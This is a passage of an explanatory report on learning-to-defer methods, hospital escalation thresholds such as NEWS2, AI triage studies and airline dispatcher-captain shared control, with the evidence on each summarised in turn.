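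Training the classifier jointly with the rejector, the model that decides which cases go to the expert, is most useful when the classifier is too small, or has too little data, to learn the whole task. A two-stage system, which trains the classifier first and the rejector second, is easier to maintain because a hospital can leave an approved diagnostic model untouched and retrain only the rejector when the staff change. Its classifier is also trained to handle every case, so when no expert is available it is a better substitute than one that did not learn the expert's cases.

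Consistency is also not a conclusive reason to prefer joint training, because it assumes a model that can represent any rule. *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* (2025) notes that the standard surrogates lack a stronger guarantee for restricted models. Minimising the surrogate may not find a classifier and rejector that together make no errors, even when the restricted class contains such a pair.

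### Impossible probabilities and weakened classifiers

The softmax surrogate can lead to the right decision and still give a useless estimate of the expert's reliability. The designer estimates reliability by dividing the share for deferral by 1 minus that share. In the example, 0.44/0.56 recovers the nurse's 80% accuracy. If an overconfident network gives deferral a share of 0.6, the same calculation puts her accuracy at 150%.

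Verma and Nalisnick found such impossible values for 39.4% of the test images in a CIFAR-10 experiment. Capping them at 100% doesn't help much, because an expert who makes mistakes is then rated as certain to be right. A manager who has to ration reviews or weigh their cost needs to know how much better the expert is, and the capped figure is too high.

Their fix, called one-vs-all, replaces the competing shares with a separate yes-or-no probability for each class and another for whether the expert is right. None of these can exceed 1. The average gap between the expert's estimated and actual reliability fell from 7.6 to 3.0 percentage points, with no loss of accuracy. Cao and colleagues later showed that the fault comes from a loss that treats deferral exactly like another class, not from the softmax function. The classes exclude one another, but the expert can be right whichever class is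 correct. They kept softmax for the classes and estimated the expert's reliability separately.

Adding a review cost to the surrogate can also cause underfitting, in which the classifier fails to learn patterns that its data would support. *When More Experts Hurt* (Liu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) reports that Narasimhan and colleagues traced this problem in 2022 to a side effect of the cost, which gives some weight to the wrong answers as well as the right one. The more classes there are, the more this blurs the difference between the best answer and the next best. Narasimhan and colleagues adjusted for the cost after training, and Liu and several coauthors of the 2026 paper later found a way to remove the unwanted weight during training.

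### Choosing among several experts

With several experts, the best rule compares the classifier with the expert most likely to be right on the case. The surrogate loss adds a deferral score for each expert and a term for each expert who answered correctly. In principle, adding an expert cannot hurt, since the system can ignore her.

Liu and colleagues found that adding experts can make the system worse in practice. The divisor in the table above becomes 1 plus the sum of all the experts' chances of being right. With one nurse who is right 80% of the time, the shares for "routine" and "soon" are 0.28 and 0.17. With ten such nurses, the divisor is 9 and the shares shrink to 0.06 and 0.03. The order is still correct, but the gap is so small that the classifier has trouble learning which share is larger.

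They tested this on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, with simulated dog experts. Each expert was 85% accurate on its own five breeds, 75% accurate on other dogs, and guessed on everything else. Going from 4 experts to 20 raised the system's error rate from 42.7% to 48.0% with the softmax surrogate. With one-vs-all, the fix for miscalibration, the error rate rose from 45.8% to 66.6%, so the fix made the system more vulnerable to this problem.

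Their solution counts only one expert per training case, the one with the highest current score among those who answered correctly. The sum in the divisor then becomes the chance that at least one expert is right, which can't exceed 1. With 20 experts, the error rates were 41.3% and 42.3%. On MiceBone, a dataset with answers from real people, going from two experts to eight raised the softmax surrogate's error rate from 15.2% to 16.7%, while the corrected version's fell from 15.2% to 13.4%. The proof that the method finds the best rule assumes that the most accurate expert on a case also adds the most to what the others know. This assumption may fail when the two best experts trained together and make the same mistakes.

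A system can also consult more than one expert on the same case. *Towards Robust Human–AI Decision-Making via Learning-to-Defer* (Montreuil, 2026) develops methods for choosing the best few experts, for both one-stage and two-stage training.

The available experts also change as shifts begin and end. *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (Dang, Montreuil and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that learns while it operates, chooses only among the experts who are present, and receives feedback only on whether the answer it chose was right. It must sometimes pick an option at random to learn about the others, which is easier to justify for labelling photographs than for treating patients.

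A model has no record of a new expert's decisions to learn from. Madras and colleagues suggested pooling many people's decisions, reasoning that people tend to make similar errors, but this fails for a newcomer with unusual strengths. *Learning to Defer to a Population*, by Tailor and colleagues (2024), instead trains the system on many different experts so it can adapt to an unfamiliar one from a small sample of that person's answers. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* distinguishes the problem of a new expert from that of a known expert whose accuracy changes over time.

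### Deciding what to send with the case

The methods described so far treat the expert's information as fixed. *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (Montreuil, Montreuil and colleagues, 2026) lets the system choose both the expert and an extra source of information to send them, such as retrieved documents or further details of a transaction. Each source has a fee, and the system must choose before seeing what the source contains.

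For each expert, the best rule first picks the information source, or none, that minimizes the source's fee plus the expected cost of her errors. It then adds each expert's own fee and picks the expert with the lowest total. The right choice can therefore be an expert who would do worse than another if neither had extra information. Suppose, with invented figures, that a generalist errs on 20% of cases alone and on 5% with the patient's earlier scans, while a specialist errs on 10% either way. If an error costs 20, the scans cost 0.5 and both experts charge the same, then before their fees the generalist with the scans costs 1.5 and the specialist alone costs 2.

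Training one part of a system to choose the expert and another to choose the source of advice, and multiplying their losses, can give the wrong answer. Montreuil and colleagues construct a case in which one expert has a penalty of 0.10 without advice and 0.90 with it, while the other has a penalty of 0.20 either way. The best choice is the first expert without advice. With one common form of loss, however, each expert's combined score is twice the square root of the product of their two penalties, which is 0.60 for the first expert and 0.40 for the second. The system picks the second expert, whose score is lower, because the first expert's score includes the penalty for advice that the system would never have used.

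Their alternative uses one expert's unaided answer as a reference and learns how often every other option fails when the reference is right and when it is wrong. If an option fails 10% of the time when the reference is right and 60% when it is wrong, and the reference is wrong on 20% of similar cases, the option's overall error rate is 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.6, or 20%. The reference's result is known for every training case, so even cases with no purchased advice are useful for training. When all the advice was available in training, this method had the lowest average loss on FEVER, a fact-checking dataset, at every fee the researchers tried. The method needs every expert's unaided answer on every training case, which is cheap if the experts are other models but expensive if they are doctors.

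### An early test on clinical data

Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues (2023), in *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis via complementarity-driven deferral*, applied learned deferral to screening for breast cancer and tuberculosis. Their two-stage system, CoDoC, is an add-on that leaves the diagnostic AI unchanged, according to Maginative's *Google Proposes CoDoC, a Medical AI that Knows When to Defer*. It uses the AI's confidence score, the clinicians' decision and the confirmed diagnosis from past cases to learn at which scores the clinicians were more often right, and it doesn't need the images.

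CoDoC produced 25% fewer false positives than the British practice of having two people read each mammogram and another settle disagreements. It missed no more cancers and cut the clinicians' workload by 66%. For tuberculosis, it reduced false positives by 5% to 15% when combined with three of five commercial AI systems, again without more missed cases.

CoDoC is easy to add because it uses only the model's score, but this means it treats two images with the same score identically, even if clinicians find one easy and the other hard. Madras and colleagues had already noted this weakness in rejectors based only on the model's score. For their expert who was unreliable on younger defendants, they used a rejector that also took the case itself as input.

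The comparison also relied on past records of clinicians reading mammograms in their normal work, and Google DeepMind (2023) described the setting as hypothetical. The results therefore show what would have happened if the clinicians had read the deferred cases just as well in a queue containing only those cases.

Breast screening has since moved ahead mainly with simpler rules. In their 2026 review, *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening*, Roy, Sossavi and Molière conclude that using AI to triage mammograms consistently halves radiologists' workload without reducing detection. Replacing the second reader with AI may just move the work to the people who settle disagreements. In the GEMINI study, reported in *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening*, two people read every mammogram. If they decided not to recall a woman but the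 AI disagreed, a fixed hard trigger, rather than a learned rejector, sent the case to two or three senior readers. Even so, *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (2026) describes modern AI as not yet widely adopted in screening programmes.

### Too few real answers from experts

Learning to defer needs cases with both a correct answer and the expert's own answer, but the expert's answer is often missing. Mozannar and Sontag tested this on 50,000 images that had only correct labels and 5,000 that also had answers from people. They trained a model on the 5,000 to predict when a person would err, used its predictions for the images without human answers, and then trained the whole system. The system was right on 96.3% of test images, compared with 95.2% for the person alone and 95.1% for the two-stage method. The person still had to label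 nearly half of the images.

The rejector mainly lacks examples of the expert's mistakes. A person who is right 95.2% of the time makes about 240 errors in 5,000 images, or 24 per class if they are evenly spread. If a hospital has 1,000 reviewed cases and the doctor errs on 5% of them, the rejector has only 50 errors from which to learn where she is weak.

Many experiments avoid the shortage by simulating the expert. In several of Mozannar and Sontag's tests, the simulated expert was perfect on some classes and guessed on the others, a pattern that a rejector can learn by recognising the class. The person in the 5,000-image test was also a composite, created by drawing answers at random from about fifty annotators per image, which averages out any one person's blind spots. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* takes changes in accuracy from real annotators but still simulates the expert's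 decisions. Good results on such benchmarks show that the training method can find a pattern when there is one, but they are weaker evidence of how much a hospital would gain from its own staff's records.

### Bias from the expert and bias from the selection

A rejector trained only for accuracy can pass on an expert's bias. The loss counts errors the same way whichever group they affect, so the system may send a group's cases to an expert who is more accurate overall but harsher on that group. Madras and colleagues added a penalty for differences between groups in the whole system's false positive and false negative rates. When they simulated a highly biased expert, their system deferred at different rates for the two groups to offset the bias, and it balanced accuracy and fairness better than a system that ignored the expert's behaviour.

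The penalty works only if the recorded correct answers are fair. When those answers come from a majority vote among people who share the expert's prejudice, the prejudiced answer is recorded as correct, and neither the loss nor the penalty can detect the prejudice.

A fair expert doesn't guarantee a fair system. In Mozannar and Sontag's test on tweets, the classifier wrongly flagged tweets in African-American English more often than other tweets, with a gap of 0.226 between the two false positive rates. The simulated expert was equally accurate on both kinds of tweet and had a gap of only 0.03. When the two-stage method combined the classifier and the expert, the gap grew to 0.449. Their joint method did not significantly reduce the disparity. A designer therefore has to measure fairness on the combined decisions.

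The choice of which cases to defer can also distort the expert's judgement. *Too Much of the Same* (Pesenti, Teso and colleagues, 2026) showed that rejectors tend to defer the class that was rare in training. On chest X-rays where the rarer class made up 3.2% of the training data, three methods deferred about a tenth of all cases but 38% to 48% of the rare ones. This may be sensible, since a model has had little chance to learn rare cases, but it gives the expert an unusual mix of cases.

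The researchers then asked 226 people to each sort 150 photographs of galaxies into smooth and non-smooth. One group saw equal numbers of both, while the others saw sets in which 90% of the images were of one kind. People classified smooth galaxies correctly 72% of the time in the balanced set, 62% when most galaxies were smooth, and 79% when few were. They also did worse on non-smooth galaxies when most of the galaxies were non-smooth.

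This is the opposite of what happens in airport security screening, where people tend to miss rare dangerous objects. Pesenti and colleagues suggest that participants expected a more even mix and began to doubt themselves after giving the same answer many times in a row. In the uneven groups, people who changed their answer after a long run were more often wrong. That explanation comes from an exploratory analysis. The participants were also recruited and paid online and received no feedback, so radiologists may react differently.

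The finding still matters because the deferral rule compares the model with an expert whose reliability was measured on an ordinary mix of cases, and that measurement may not hold once the rejector changes the mix. Pesenti and colleagues propose telling experts that the mix of deferred cases may be uneven, or building the effect into the deferral model. A designer can also remeasure the expert's accuracy on the deferred cases.

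## How do hospitals set the point at which a patient is escalated?

Most British hospitals decide when to escalate a patient using a points system that a nurse can work out at the bedside. The Royal College of Physicians' *National Early Warning Score (NEWS) 2* (2017) describes the current version, NEWS2, which converts routine measurements into a total score and sets a response for each range of scores. When the college published the first version in 2012, hospitals were using many different scoring systems, and the same score could mean something different when staff changed wards. NEWS2 is for people aged 16 and over who aren't pregnant, because childhood and pregnancy change how the body responds to acute illness.

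### How vital signs become points

The nurse takes six measurements and gives each one 0 to 3 points, depending on how far it is from normal. A patient who needs extra oxygen gets 2 more points.

| Measurement | 0 points | 1 point | 2 points | 3 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breaths per minute | 12–20 | 9–11 | 21–24 | 8 or fewer, 25 or more |
| Oxygen saturation | 96% or more | 94–95% | 92–93% | 91% or less |
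| Systolic blood pressure (mmHg) | 111–219 | 101–110 | 91–100 | 90 or less, 220 or more |
| Pulse per minute | 51–90 | 41–50, 91–110 | 111–130 | 40 or fewer, 131 or more |
| Consciousness | Alert | | | Newly confused, responds only to voice or pain, or unresponsive |
| Temperature (°C) | 36.1–38.0 | 35.1–36.0, 38.1–39.0 | 39.1 or more | 35.0 or less |

An alert patient might have a breathing rate of 22 a minute, an oxygen saturation of 95% without extra oxygen, a systolic pressure of 108, a pulse of 96 and a temperature of 38.4°C. None of these readings is alarming, but together they score 6 points, which is enough for an urgent review. A patient can reach 12 points without scoring 3 on any one reading. The college therefore argues against systems that react only to an extreme reading. It cites an analysis of almost 104,000 admissions in which 44 sets of single-reading criteria tended to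 set off many alerts, while NEWS separated high-risk from low-risk patients well.

Some patients with chronic lung disease have a target oxygen saturation of only 88% to 92%, and too much oxygen can harm them. Hospitals score these patients on a separate scale, on which a saturation of 97% on extra oxygen scores 3 points instead of 0. A competent clinician must decide to use this scale and record the decision, and staff cross out the other scale on the chart.

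### Who comes, and how soon

The responses are in a separate chart, the Royal College of Physicians' *Clinical response to the NEWS trigger thresholds* (2017):

| Score | Minimum monitoring | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Every 12 hours | Routine monitoring continues |
| 1–4 | Every 4–6 hours | A registered nurse assesses the patient and decides whether to monitor more often or escalate |
| 3 for any one measurement | Every hour | The nurse informs the patient's medical team, which reviews the patient and decides whether to escalate |
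| 5–6 | Every hour | The nurse informs the medical team immediately and requests an urgent assessment by someone competent in acute illness |
| 7 or more | Continuous | The nurse immediately informs a doctor of at least specialist registrar level, and a team with critical care and advanced airway skills makes an emergency assessment |

At 7 points or more, staff also consider moving the patient to a high-dependency or intensive care unit. The score therefore determines both how urgent the escalation is and what skills the person receiving it needs.

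The college lets each hospital decide how quickly the chart's "urgent" response must come, provided the response is available at all hours and responders put it ahead of their other duties. Primary Care Notebook, a reference site for clinicians, gives specific times for suspected sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. At 5 or 6 points, a doctor in at least the second year of postgraduate training, or an equivalent clinician, should see the patient within an hour, and antibiotics can wait up to three hours while staff look for the source of infection. At higher scores, staff recalculate the score every 30 minutes and call a senior decision-maker or critical care if the patient hasn't improved within an hour.

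Any concern about a patient is grounds for escalation, even if the score is low. A nurse who thinks the score is too low or too high must go to a more senior clinician, so nurses can't dismiss an alert alone. Staff should write down their reasons for not acting on a score. If nobody knows whether a patient's confusion is new, staff treat it as new, which scores 3.

### How the college chose the cut-offs

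The college's working group set the points by comparing existing scores and adjusting them according to its members' clinical opinion. To choose the thresholds, it examined how often each total would trigger an alert and how well that total predicted death in hospital. The group didn't give errors and reviews the numerical weights that Chow's rule requires, but it worried that an oversensitive score would overwhelm hospitals and be discredited, and that an insensitive one would cause staff to miss the chance to treat patients early.

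Members of the group then tested NEWS on nearly 200,000 sets of observations from about 35,000 admissions to one hospital. They counted how many alerts each score needed for every patient who had a cardiac arrest, went unexpectedly to intensive care or died within 24 hours. NEWS needed fewer than any of the 33 scores they compared it with.

Later evidence supports setting the main threshold at 5 points. Among 2,003 patients with sepsis in emergency departments, 8% of those whose first score was below 5 went to intensive care or died. The share was 23% at 5 or 6 points, 27% at 7 or 8, and 35% at 9 or more. The risk rises most sharply at the threshold, although 8% is still substantial. All of these patients had sepsis, so the percentages don't apply to a whole ward.

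The best documented decision is how to respond to a single extreme reading. In 2012 the group gave a score of 3 on one measurement the same level of alert as a total score of 5, because its members thought nobody should ignore a pulse of 40. A large analysis then found that escalating on single readings as well would increase the workload by 40% but detect only 3% more bad outcomes. If both figures are relative to the 5-point trigger, each extra detection takes about 13 times as many responses as the average detection under that trigger. In 2017 the college downgraded the response to a single extreme reading to a review by the ward's own doctors.

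The workload a threshold will create is hard to forecast. The college estimates that about 5% of patients in a typical acute admissions area will score 5 or more, but that about 20% of observation sets in a large hospital may do so. Part of the gap may arise because nurses measure sicker patients more often under the rule. If 5 patients in 100 are checked hourly and the rest every six hours, those 5 account for 120 of the day's 500 observation sets, or 24%. A hospital planning its staffing should therefore count new patients crossing the threshold separately from repeat alerts for patients the team already knows about.

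A different purpose can justify a different threshold. The college cites a study that used a score of 3 to decide which emergency patients to screen for severe sepsis. This threshold identified 93% of the patients at risk, but 23% of the others also reached it. That may be acceptable when the result is a further check, but it would take up a lot of staff time if the result were a call to a critical care team.

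Any such rule is hard to test on hospital records because a successful escalation can look like a false alarm. If a high score brings a team that prevents a cardiac arrest, the records show a high score with no bad outcome. The working group concluded that it is hard to judge a score separately from the response it triggers. An AI model trained on the same records may wrongly learn that patients who received prompt help were never in danger.

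The college also put uniformity ahead of local accuracy. It wants hospitals to keep the NEWS2 points and thresholds unchanged, even in electronic records that calculate the score automatically, whereas British pathologists advise laboratories to negotiate their limits for urgent calls with each clinic. A locally adjusted score might fit one hospital's patients better, but staff from other hospitals could misread it. Hospitals instead adapt who is on the response team.

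### Five-level triage scales

Emergency departments also sort patients when they arrive, often on a five-level scale. With the Emergency Severity Index, which is common in the United States, a nurse first asks whether the patient needs an immediate life-saving intervention, and then whether waiting would be dangerous. If neither applies, the nurse estimates how many kinds of test or treatment the patient will need, and checks the vital signs before assigning a middle or low level.

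A triage scale relies more on the nurse's judgement than NEWS2 does, and its main purpose is to set the order in which patients are seen. According to the Royal College of Physicians, triage systems aren't designed to detect deterioration through repeated measurements. A patient whom the nurse correctly rated as able to wait can become an emergency an hour later, so a department may need both a triage scale and NEWS2.

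### AI as a triage score

Machine learning models can use more information than six vital signs. Ashour (2026) is a meta-analysis of 27 studies of AI and remote triage. Four of them tested how well AI models predicted critical illness or deterioration among adults in emergency departments. Their pooled AUC (area under the curve) was 0.874, which means that a model would score a random patient who became critically ill or deteriorated above a random patient who didn't about 87% of the time. In the four studies that compared AI directly with another method, the AI's AUC was 0.065 to 0.120 higher.

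Ashour also modelled 10,000 emergency visits and estimated that AI-assisted triage would miss 12 to 38 fewer critical cases and cause 45 to 120 more false escalations. That is between about 1 and 10 extra false escalations for each missed case avoided. Most clinicians would probably accept even the highest ratio if their department had room for the extra patients. But the figures depend on assumptions about how common critical illness is and where the threshold is set, and no hospital has observed them in practice.

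A hospital can't choose its threshold from a model's AUC, even a high one, because AUC summarises how well the model ranks patients across all possible thresholds and the hospital uses only one or two. Two models with the same AUC can perform differently at the threshold in use, for instance if one confuses mildly ill patients with healthy ones and the other misses some of the sickest.

The AUC also doesn't measure calibration. If a well-calibrated model's risk estimates were all halved, the AUC would stay the same because the ranking of patients wouldn't change. But a patient whose true risk is 15% would get an estimate of 7.5%, and a rule that escalates patients above 10% would miss them. Ashour found that the studies often gave incomplete results for calibration and for performance at particular thresholds, and that few had tested their models at other hospitals.

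Taylor and colleagues provide more useful evidence from a working department, where they evaluated an AI tool that advises triage nurses. According to Xi's (2026) summary in *Emergency department triaging decisions supported by artificial intelligence*, nurses using the tool identified patients who needed critical care more accurately, and patients moved through the department faster. The nurse still makes the decision, so the results depend on how nurses respond to the advice as well as how good it is.

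There is much less evidence for general practice. *AI Triage in Primary Care* (Alamoudi, Kontopantelis and colleagues, 2026) examined 22 studies of AI triage. Nineteen used real patient data from hospitals or emergency departments, and the three from primary care used invented cases or interviews. Meanwhile, monthly online consultations with English practices rose from about 2.7 million in October 2023 to 8.3 million two years later. A threshold from an emergency department is unlikely to suit these consultations, because the patients are less often seriously ill and nobody has measured their pulse or blood pressure.

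Alamoudi and colleagues also found that few studies report results by age, ethnicity, language or income. They suggest reviewing the model whenever its sensitivity differs between groups by more than a set limit, such as five percentage points, which is a threshold for escalating a problem with the system rather than a patient.

### One reader or two

The evidence is stronger for breast screening, where the Swedish MASAI trial tested an AI threshold in about 106,000 randomised women. In the control group, two radiologists read each mammogram, as in standard screening. In the other group, software gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10, so the AI never cleared a woman by itself. This rule is simpler than CoDoC because it doesn't estimate whether the AI or the radiologist is more reliable at a given score.

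Hernström and colleagues reported in *The Lancet Digital Health* in 2025 that radiologists made 44% fewer readings in the AI group than in the control group (61,248 versus 109,692). Screening found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without it. The share of women with a false alarm was nearly the same, at 1.5% with AI and 1.4% without it.

Single readings could still have missed some dangerous cancers even though more cancers were detected overall, so the researchers counted interval cancers, which are found after a negative screening and before the next one is due. Gommers and colleagues reported in *The Lancet* in 2026 that there were 1.55 per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the control group. The difference could be due to chance, but the trial met its aim of ruling out an increase of 20% or more. Screening caught 80.5% of cancers with AI and 73.8% without it, and specificity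 was 98.5% in both groups.

The result supports the procedure as a whole more than it supports the cut-off between 9 and 10. Radiologists in the AI group also saw the software's risk scores and its marks on suspicious areas, which may explain much of the extra detection. The trial didn't compare cut-offs, so it doesn't show whether sending scans with a score of 9 to two readers would be worth the extra work.

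### ChatGPT Health and the emergency threshold

When an AI system answers patients directly, no nurse is present to override a low score. Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) tested OpenAI's consumer health service in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*. Clinicians at Mount Sinai in New York wrote 60 patient descriptions, covering 30 situations with and without findings such as vital signs and test results. The researchers varied the patient's race and gender, whether the message included a statement playing down the symptoms, and whether the patient had trouble getting care. The service gave 960 answers and had to pick one of four levels of urgency in each: stay at home, see a doctor within weeks, see one within 24 to 48 hours, or go to the emergency department now.

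News reports focused on the finding that the service under-triaged 52% of emergencies. That figure comes from 64 answers about two conditions, an asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis (a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood). The service under-triaged the patient in 33 of those answers, 28 of them about asthma. In additional tests on stroke, severe allergic reaction, meningitis and a torn aorta, it sent the patient to the emergency department in all 128 answers. Across both sets, it under-triaged the patient in 17% of answers about emergencies, though that percentage also depends on which conditions the researchers chose.

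Several of the failures came from misjudging urgency rather than failing to recognise the illness. One answer identified the pattern as early or mild ketoacidosis, noted that the patient was alert and keeping fluids down, and still recommended seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours. NEWS2 wouldn't have caught this patient either, because the pulse of 104 scores 1 point and the listed breathing rate and oxygen saturation score 0. The danger showed in the blood tests, which NEWS2 doesn't include. A service that receives laboratory results could use a hard trigger for values that indicate ketoacidosis, whatever the patient's general condition. The asthma patient's listed readings, by contrast, score 4 or 5 points, right at the NEWS2 threshold for an urgent review.

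ChatGPT Health also recommended overly urgent care in 65% of its answers about patients who could safely stay at home. According to Healthcare Brew (2026), it didn't send any of the non-urgent patients to the emergency room, and mostly gave advice such as booking an appointment. The two kinds of error occur at different boundaries of the four-level scale. A designer could therefore reduce both by making the service quicker to recommend emergency care and slower to recommend a routine visit.

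A statement that played down the symptoms also moved the threshold. Where two neighbouring levels were both acceptable, the recommendation shifted in 13% of answers with such a statement and 3% without. The service's hard trigger for suicide risk, an on-screen crisis notice, shouldn't depend on irrelevant additions to the message, but it did. For a patient who had thought of a method of suicide, the notice appeared in all 16 answers when the message described only symptoms and history, and in none of the 16 when the message also contained vital signs and laboratory values.

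### The reply and the retest

OpenAI spokesperson Brianna Bower told Healthcare Brew that the design "does not reflect how health conversations in ChatGPT typically unfold". The prompt instructed the service to use only the information in the message and to choose a level even if it would normally ask questions first.

Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, tested how much this matters. They ran the 60 original descriptions through six leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, but not through ChatGPT Health itself. On the four asthma and ketoacidosis descriptions, the models under-triaged 17% of the time with the original prompt. That rate rose to 50% when the researchers rewrote the messages in a patient's words and let the models answer freely. It fell to 21% when the models had to answer the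 same rewritten messages with a single letter.

Every free-text answer that counted as a miss advised the patient to see a doctor soon, typically the same day, and many also advised going to the emergency department under certain conditions. Across all 60 descriptions, 60% of the free-text answers made escalation conditional, for example on a glucose reading above 250. The language models that judged the answers scored only the main recommendation, so such an answer counted as "24 to 48 hours". The physician who checked a sample of the answers also disagreed that the asthma patient had to go to the emergency department.

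The retest shows that 52% isn't a reliable estimate of how often chatbots miss emergencies, but it doesn't establish that ChatGPT Health is safe. The researchers tested other systems, and their design couldn't fully separate a change in the advice from a change in how it was scored. Conditional advice is also risky because it leaves the patient to take the measurement, compare it with the threshold and act, possibly while short of breath or confused. To test this, researchers would have to let the conversation continue and record what patients do.

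Escalating cases when an AI reports low confidence may not catch the emergencies it misses. In *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026), researchers asked each chatbot for a triage level and a confidence rating. Of 1,665 confidence ratings, 95.6% were "high", including those for all 23 emergencies that the chatbots under-triaged, so a rule that handed over every case rated below "high" would have caught none of them.

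Another possible trigger is disagreement between two models. *Few-Shot Large Language Models for Actionable Triage Categorization of Online Patient Inquiries* found that two models were reliable when they agreed on self-care, but not when they agreed on urgent review by a clinician. A clinic could use agreement to settle some self-care messages and still have a person check the urgent ones. The models tested were small or older, so the pattern needs checking on current systems before anyone relies on it.

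### Loosening oversight in stages

A hospital that can't yet estimate an AI system's error rate can start by having a human check every case, then reduce the checks as evidence accumulates. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, in Becker's Hospital Review, describes a pilot of this kind that Utah began in October 2026. An AI system from the company Nolla Health issues new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit, choosing only from a short list of topical treatments. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients. For the next 400, physicians review the decisions afterwards, and from then on they check a weekly sample.

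The first change matters most because physicians can then no longer stop a bad prescription. A hundred cases are limited evidence for that step, since even if physicians found no serious errors among them, the true rate could still be as high as about 3%, with 95% confidence. After 500 cases without a serious error, the upper limit would be about 0.6%. A 3% rate may be tolerable for acne creams, where most mistakes do little harm, but the same schedule would be hard to justify for a drug that can kill. The number of cases needed before each step should depend on how much harm an error could do, and serious errors in one stage should delay the next.

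## How do airline dispatchers and pilots share the decision to fly?

US airlines require two people to agree before a flight leaves. One is the captain, whom the regulations call the pilot in command. The other is the aircraft dispatcher, a licensed specialist on the ground who plans the flight, studies the weather along the route and follows the aircraft's progress. In a hospital, by contrast, a nurse passes the case to someone more senior when a patient's score rises.

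### Two signatures

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) sets out their duties in section 121.533 of the US aviation regulations, *Responsibility for operational control*, which dates from 1964. The captain and the dispatcher are jointly responsible for planning the flight, delaying it and releasing it for departure. The dispatcher must also monitor the flight, send the crew any information they need for safety, and cancel or redispatch the flight if either of them thinks it can't operate safely as planned. The dispatcher must therefore act on the captain's opinion that a flight is unsafe, even without sharing it.

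The FAA's *Part 121 Air Carrier Operational Control* (2016), guidance for airlines, explains that joint responsibility is meant to reduce errors by making the dispatcher and pilot coordinate closely. Both must sign the release, and they may sign only if both believe the flight can be conducted safely. The dispatcher may let someone else sign for a particular flight but can't delegate the authority to dispatch it. If conditions change enough to require an amended release, both must agree again. The second person catches fewer errors if the two often make the same mistakes.

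The guidance also covers what makes a second opinion useful. Sales and finance staff may share an operations centre with dispatchers, but they mustn't have authority over safety decisions. After a fatal accident in January 2000, US accident investigators recommended that the FAA instruct airlines not to suggest continuing a flight for the sake of the schedule. An airline must normally be able to connect dispatcher and crew within four minutes anywhere on the route, without relying on air traffic control's radio system. The FAA also wants airlines to have a procedure for moving a dispatcher's other flights to a colleague when one flight has an emergency, because the extra work could lead to mistakes on those flights too.

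Once the aircraft is in the air, the captain is in command and authority is shared less equally. Under section 121.557, a captain in an emergency may depart from normal procedures as far as safety requires. A dispatcher who learns of an emergency must tell the captain, find out what the captain has decided and record it. In a legal interpretation, the FAA (2010) concluded that a dispatcher may not declare an emergency against the captain's judgement. The dispatcher may declare an emergency alone, and take any action that seems necessary, only when the captain can't be reached.

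The default also changes at takeoff. A missing signature keeps an aircraft on the ground, but a flight already under way continues unless someone speaks up. In Baum and Laux's terms for human oversight, the dispatcher is a gate before departure. After takeoff, the dispatcher has to notice a problem and reach the captain in time.

### A flight to Miami

*Alternative Architectures for Distributed Cooperative Problem-Solving in the National Airspace System* (Smith, Billings and colleagues, 1999), a set of case studies by university and NASA researchers, describes a flight on which the shared decision went wrong. A Boeing 727 was flying from Dallas to Miami when its dispatcher saw a line of thunderstorms stretching from Tampa Bay to the Miami area. He recommended that the captain turn east to the Atlantic coast and then fly south, to reach Miami ahead of the storms. The captain agreed, air traffic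 control approved the change, and the aircraft turned.

The next controller refused the new route because the east coast was too busy, and sent the aircraft back to its original path down the west coast. The aircraft also had to slow down for traffic, which used more fuel. The captain didn't tell the dispatcher. The dispatcher had about 30 other flights to look after, believed he had solved this one's problem, and didn't notice the change.

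As the crew prepared to turn towards Miami, the storms closed the airport. The captain didn't call the dispatcher until the crew had to circle. Every other airport the aircraft could use either had storms or was on the far side of them, and the aircraft wasn't authorised to land at Key West. Low on fuel, the crew flew through the line of storms in very heavy turbulence and landed at Miami. Nobody was seriously injured.

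The storms had moved much as the dispatcher expected, so nothing in the weather prompted him to look at the flight again. The captain and the controller could change the route, but the dispatcher had the weather information that showed why the change was dangerous. The regulations required the crew to notify the dispatcher of a significant change, but the crew had to judge whether the change was significant, and they lacked the information to do so. An AI agent that escalates only when it considers a development important can fail in the same way.

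Smith and colleagues consider two remedies. Airlines could give crews the same wide view of the weather that dispatchers have, which would probably have helped on this flight. But crews with their own weather display might call their dispatchers less often, and a captain can't absorb all the information relevant to every possible problem. Alternatively, software could alert the dispatcher whenever a flight's route changes significantly, without relying on the crew's judgement. Dispatchers might then stop watching for changes themselves, so a situation the designer hadn't anticipated could go unnoticed. A crew's failure to act would be especially hard for software to detect, because no change of route would set off the alert. The researchers suggest that using both remedies may be safer than relying on either alone.

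### Permission and exception

Airlines and the FAA must also decide who chooses a flight's route before departure. Until 1992, the FAA's traffic managers, who control the flow of flights across regions, mostly told airlines which route to use. Smith and colleagues call this "management by directive" and compare it with two later arrangements.

Under management by permission, introduced in 1992, the FAA still assigned a standard route, but an airline could ask for a different one. A specialist at the FAA's national command centre checked each request with the regional centres involved. One airline made 15,279 requests in a year and received approval for 75% of them, saving an estimated 13.4 million pounds of fuel, or about 1,170 pounds per approved flight. Airline staff also learned from the conversations which routes were workable at which times of day. But every request took up staff time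 on both sides, and the airlines thought the FAA refused too many.

In 1995 the FAA moved many flights from management by permission to management by exception. An airline could now file the route it wanted, subject to some limits, and traffic managers stepped in only when they saw a problem such as severe weather or congestion.

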